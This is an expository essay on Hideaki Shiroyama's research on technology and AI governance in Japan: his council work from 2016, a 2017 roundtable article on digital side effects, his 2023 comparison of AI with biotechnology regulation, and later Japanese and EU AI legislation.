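Shiroyama brought these subjects together in his 2018 book *Kagaku gijutsu to seiji* ("Science, technology and politics"), published by Minerva Shobo. In a summary on the University of Tokyo's website, he argues that politics and technology influence each other. Politics shapes technology because decisions about risk and innovation involve trade-offs and uncertainty, which leave room for political discretion. Much then depends on how the parties acquire the ability to judge a technology and on what incentives they have. The nuclear case fits this closely, since NISA lacked the ability and the operators lacked the incentive.

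Technology in turn changes politics. New means of transport and communication helped bring about globalisation, and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks have altered relations between states. Shiroyama expected that more personalised communication and the use of AI would also affect the political process.

The book has three parts. The first covers the actors and ways of handling risk, including accident investigation and the sharing of information about incidents. The second covers how knowledge is created and introduced into society, and how one technology gives way to another. The third extends both subjects to international cooperation, including security risks. Shiroyama describes the book as an overview. Its main value is that it treats promoting technology and controlling its risks as parts of one political process. Japan's ministries, by contrast, had usually either separated the two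 or, as with nuclear power, left both to the same office.

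## How AI entered his work, and what he says about governing it

Shiroyama began working on AI in the autumn of 2016 through a government council, applying methods he had already used on nanotechnology and nuclear power. His own research followed over the next few years and led to a March 2023 working paper on how AI compares with biotechnology and what kinds of rules suit them.

### The AI Network Society council

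In February 2016 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications started a study group on "AI networking", its term for AI systems that work over networks and with one another. At a meeting of G7 ministers in Japan that April, Sanae Takaichi, who headed the ministry, handed out eight draft principles for AI development, and the other governments agreed to continue the discussion at the OECD and elsewhere. The ministry then expanded the study group into the AI Network Society council. Under its draft terms of reference, the council was to write guidelines explaining the principles and develop scenarios of how AI might affect different parts of society.

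Shiroyama most likely joined when the council began. The minutes of the study group's first meeting do not list him as present. He attended the council's first meeting on 31 October 2016, and the minutes list him as a steering officer and chair of the impact assessment subcommittee. He chaired the subcommittee's first meeting ten days later, and a later, undated membership list still names him as chair. An early list also names him as a member of the other subcommittee, which worked on the principles for developers.

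The ministry still listed him as a steering officer in June 2023, December 2024 and March 2025. He is not on its list for 30 September 2025, which includes no explanation for the change. He had joined the council's AI governance study group by June 2023, and he was still on the group's lists for November 2025 and August 2026.

The council's guidelines are collective documents, so his slides for the first meeting are better evidence of his own views. In them he distinguished risk assessment from technology assessment. Risk assessment measures harm by multiplying its probability by its size. Technology assessment also covers benefits, as well as effects such as job losses, which may be good for some people and bad for others. He wanted the council to do both together, because how much risk a society accepts depends partly on the benefits and who receives them. People may reject a technology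 with a large total benefit if only a few of them gain.

Some considerations cannot be weighed in this way. Shiroyama called human rights and human dignity "trump cards", and used animal experiments to explain the idea. Someone who wants to reduce suffering will accept a necessary experiment if the researchers keep the pain to a minimum, while someone who believes animals have rights will reject it whatever the benefit. He thought the ethical status of robots might raise the same problem.

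He also warned the council about uncertainty, citing the tsunami research before Fukushima. He distinguished statistical uncertainty, where experts can estimate probabilities, from scenario uncertainty, where they can only describe what might happen, and from acknowledged ignorance. In the discussion, he suggested that the council separate fairly certain technical developments from less certain ones before assessing their social effects.

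A provisional list of risks near the end of the slides includes "loss of control" among the risks of AI's functioning, along with security, network problems and lack of transparency. The slides contain no further discussion of loss of control.

### The 2017 article on side effects

On 19 February 2017, less than four months after the council's first meeting, Shiroyama took part in a roundtable at the University of Tokyo on the unintended side effects of digital technology. All seven participants co-wrote the resulting article, *Unintended Side Effects of Digital Transition* (Sugiyama, Deguchi and colleagues, 2017). The other six were Masahiro Sugiyama and Junichiro Mori of PARI, Hiroshi Deguchi of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo, Atsuo Kishimoto of Osaka University and Roland Scholz of Danube University Krems in Austria. Ema sat on both council subcommittees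 and later became Shiroyama's most frequent co-author on AI.

The group thought that public debate had concentrated on a few topics, mainly unemployment, privacy and superintelligent machines. Their article adds a much longer list:

- a few companies controlling the platforms on which people communicate and trade
- unclear responsibility when an automated system makes a mistake
- cyberattacks by states and criminals
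- people coming to rely on machines to care for children and the elderly
- the loss of genetic privacy
- pressure on people who would rather not use digital technology at all

The participants mentioned the possibility that a general AI might outcompete humanity, but they did not stress it. They saw this lack of emphasis as typical of the Japanese discussion, which focused more on how people could live alongside AI and robots.

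Sugiyama and Scholz wrote the first draft, so the article as a whole is weak evidence of Shiroyama's personal views. But it does refer to a proposition of his in making the point that digital technology links electricity supply, health care, finance, transport and defence, so their risks become interconnected. That point is close to his analysis of nuclear safety, and in 2019 he gave a conference talk on the governance of interconnected risks.

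The authors call their results only indicative, because only seven people from a limited number of disciplines took part. Scholz went on to organise a larger European roundtable, where 17 experts put forward 42 propositions (Scholz, Bartelsman and colleagues, 2018, *Unintended side effects of the digital transition*).

### His research project on AI and biotechnology

From 2018 Shiroyama led a research project on the international governance of new information technology and biotechnology, with 26.6 million yen in direct public funding. In the project's final report, from June 2023, the team said that traditional state regulation was in difficulty because the technologies change quickly, private companies now do much of the investment and research, and cheaper tools allow ordinary citizens to develop technology as well as use it. One group studied AI and another biotechnology, while a third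 compared them with nuclear power and space debris.

In 2018 Shiroyama wrote about how to organise technology assessment for AI. That August, in his slides *「Society 5.0」と人文学・社会科学の役割* (2018), he told a government advisory panel on academic research that Japan needed to discuss what kind of society it wanted, since using technology was not an end in itself. He returned to public administration in 2019 with two articles on the division of work between people and machines and the use of AI and robots in government offices. He and Ema wrote a book chapter on AI governance and the chapter on Japan in a Council of Europe report, *Towards Regulation of AI Systems*.

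IFI has also published policy recommendations on AI, which do not necessarily represent Shiroyama's own views. The project's final report lists one among its results, a proposal for a "Risk Chain Model" that helps developers and users identify the risks of an AI service, but does not present it as his own work. Another, *International Collaboration in AI Governance* (Ema, Ichikawa and colleagues, 2023), covers Japan's response to the Council of Europe's AI convention. The 2023 working paper is a better source for his own position.

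### Five challenges

The paper, *Shinkō gijutsu gabanansu no kōzō* ("The structure of emerging technology governance"), was one of the project's final results. By emerging technologies Shiroyama means new biotechnologies, such as genome editing and synthetic biology, and new information technologies, such as AI. His working paper for the Institute for Future Initiatives begins with five challenges in governing them:

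- Technology may develop faster than rules can follow, which is known as the pacing problem.
- Its uses spread from one field to another. A general-purpose technology like AI enters many fields at the same time.
- Concerns spread too, from safety to the environment, human rights, fairness, security and climate change.
- Governments and companies have agreed on principles and now have to put them into practice, which requires knowledge of the setting in which people use the technology.
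- Emerging technologies merge, so that progress in one speeds up another.

Shiroyama's example of merging technologies is that AI can speed up the development of medicines, but also of biological weapons. He adds that weapons aimed at particular groups of people may become possible.

He does not discuss loss of control over AI, although he listed it in 2016. This leaves a gap, because much of what he recommends depends on someone detecting a problem early and changing how people use the technology. That assumes people will still be able to correct the system once they find the fault.

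### Lessons from biotechnology

Shiroyama compares AI with biotechnology, drawing on almost fifty years of experience. In 1975 about 140 people, most of them American, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on physical and biological containment for recombinant DNA experiments. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health made this a condition of research funding. Shiroyama finds Asilomar an interesting case of governance from outside government, but he repeats the criticism that the participants took a narrow view of risk and that social scientists were absent.

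When companies began to sell genetic modification technology, the United States and Europe regulated it differently. American policy from 1986 was product-based. Regulators were to judge each product by its properties under existing law, on the assumption that genetic modification carries no special risk of its own. The European rules were process-based and put everything made by genetic modification in a separate category, because the process itself might create risks.

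Europe could have chosen the product-based view, which the European Commission's research department favoured. The environment department favoured the process-based view and won, and the resulting 1990 directive covered the release of genetically modified organisms whatever their use. In 1999 the EU stopped approving new ones, and the matter became a political dispute. International bodies agreed on some general principles for assessing food safety, but the difference between the product-based and process-based approaches remained. It extended to genome editing in 2018, when the European Court of Justice ruled that genome-edited crops count as genetically modified organisms.

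Shiroyama sees a similar division over AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 as a binding law for AI in all fields. The United States relied on guidance, such as the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks (January 2023). There was also common ground. Japan's 2016 proposal to the G7 went to the OECD, which adopted AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 adopted its own version a month later. Shiroyama notes a risk that the two sides will still adopt incompatible technical standards.

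### The four elements of governance

Shiroyama draws four elements from this comparison. One is future literacy, the ability to think systematically about possible futures, together with the use of soft law, or guidance without legal force. He refers to the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's 1980 book. The dilemma is that people can still control a technology early on, when they don't know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is too late for control to make much difference. Forecasting alone cannot solve this, so a society also has to notice problems early and adjust, and soft law is quicker to adjust than legislation.

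His example of such adjustment comes from iGEM, an organisation that runs an annual competition in synthetic biology. In 2016 a team from the University of Minnesota proposed a project on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a whole wild population. iGEM had no policy on gene drives. Its safety committee consulted a wide range of people, including students, then published a policy in February 2017 and revised it in May 2019.

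His central argument is that governance should combine vertical and horizontal rules. He also wants it to draw on many disciplines, since no single group understands the whole problem. On this point he cites Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut's proposal for a global observatory on gene editing, which they made because scientists had dominated the 2015 international summit.

The remaining element is making sure that people follow principles in practice, through audits, education, and sharing information about incidents. The OECD was planning a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents, because compulsion might discourage companies from reporting near misses. Shiroyama explains this reasoning but doubts whether a voluntary system will work. In biotechnology, sharing information can be dangerous because the details might help someone build a weapon. Audits are also harder in biotechnology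 than in nuclear power, because inspectors can measure nuclear material but have to judge what a biology laboratory intends to do.

### Soft horizontal rules and hard vertical ones

Vertical rules cover one field of use, such as medicine or transport, and horizontal rules cover one technology in all its uses. Either kind can be soft or hard, hard law being binding and enforceable. Shiroyama's examples fill all four combinations:

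| | Soft law | Hard law |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | OECD AI principles; the US framework for AI risks | The EU's 1990 directive on genetically modified organisms; the EU AI Act |
| Vertical | World Health Organization guidance on AI for health | National safety rules for food, medicine and transport |

He argues that governments have traditionally used hard law in fields where safety matters most. Because those laws already exist, he says, using soft law for AI rules that apply across fields has been, in part, a realistic way to avoid excessive conflict with them. Suppose a company makes a program that helps doctors read X-rays. If medical law and AI law are both binding, they may classify the program differently or require different tests, and the company has to satisfy both. If the AI rules are only guidelines, the medical regulator can adapt them to its own procedures.

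The argument is plausible, but Shiroyama offers little direct evidence for it. The biotechnology dispute shows that a binding horizontal law can lead to lasting conflict. But that conflict was mainly between the United States and Europe, which disagreed about whether the process was risky, so softer European rules might have eased the dispute without ending it. He gives no case of a binding AI rule clashing with a binding medical or transport rule over the same product, and in 2023 there was hardly any experience to draw on.

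Avoiding conflict between rules is also a limited aim, because compatible rules can still fail to prevent harm, as Japan's voluntary measures against severe nuclear accidents did before Fukushima.

Shiroyama acknowledges that soft law can't be enforced, that the procedure for making it may lack legitimacy, and that it can be unpredictable and opaque. Its advantages, he says, are speed, flexibility, room for innovation and the chance to build real agreement and trust. He doesn't expect any country to rely on soft law alone. Even trade agreements now mention AI. Members of the digital economy agreement between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand promise to try to promote ethical frameworks for it.

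In his conclusion he says that the trend towards general-purpose technology, as seen in AI, probably makes the horizontal approach more important, as a way to regulate infrastructure that the whole of society shares. A general-purpose chatbot, for example, can give medical, legal and financial advice, and no ministry for a single field is responsible for all of it. His point makes his argument harder to sustain, because if more of the risk falls between fields, more depends on the horizontal rules, which nobody can enforce under his combination. He leaves open what determines the right combination, but suggests that the structure of an industry and its users, a country's culture and institutions, and the demands of the technology all play a part.

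Fumio Shimpo, a Keio University professor who has sat on the same government council since its early days, argues instead for regulating AI by statute. The weaknesses Shiroyama concedes give this argument much of its force, since a statute passes through parliament, is public and stays in place until parliament changes it. Shiroyama's strongest reply is the pacing problem, meaning that parliament may be slow to correct a law that no longer fits the technology. The choice depends on whether an outdated binding rule is worse than a current one that companies can ignore. The case for a statute is stronger when a technology can cause severe and irreversible harm, as in Shiroyama's own example of biological weapons.

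### Japan and the European Union since 2023

Japan's policy was already close to Shiroyama's combination when he wrote the paper. The economy ministry had concluded in July 2021 that binding horizontal requirements for AI were unnecessary for the time being, as CSIS's *Japan's Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7 Presidency* shows. Shiroyama is therefore explaining and defending an existing policy more than proposing a new one.

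In May 2025 the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, which took full effect on 1 September. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* says the Act aims to support the use of AI as much as possible within the existing legal framework. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025) explains that the Act works alongside government guidelines and older laws on personal data, copyright and consumer protection, and contrasts this approach with the European law's strict duties and penalties.

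This outcome fits Shiroyama's account fairly well. Most of the binding duties are still in laws that were not written for AI, and Japan still relies on guidelines for much of its horizontal governance. But it now has a horizontal statute too, so "horizontal" no longer corresponds exactly to "soft", although a law can be hard in form and still require little of companies. The Act does not prove him right, because Japan had preferred guidelines for years and was always likely to choose a light law.

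The European Union passed its binding AI Act, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay supports Shiroyama's point that binding horizontal rules are difficult to put into practice. It is weaker evidence for his central claim, because a law can be delayed for many reasons besides conflict with the rules for particular fields. The duties remain law, and that claim can't be properly tested until regulators apply them to products that other safety laws already cover.

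In March 2024, Shiroyama, Kishimoto, Makiko Matsuo and two others published a Tokyo Foundation report on rebuilding Japan's science and technology policy system so that it responds better to social problems. His 2023 paper ends with the question of who takes part in governing AI. He thought the rivalry between the United States and the EU had received most of the attention, and wanted to include middle powers such as Japan and Singapore, vulnerable people within each country, and developing countries, which may use new technology to skip stages of development.
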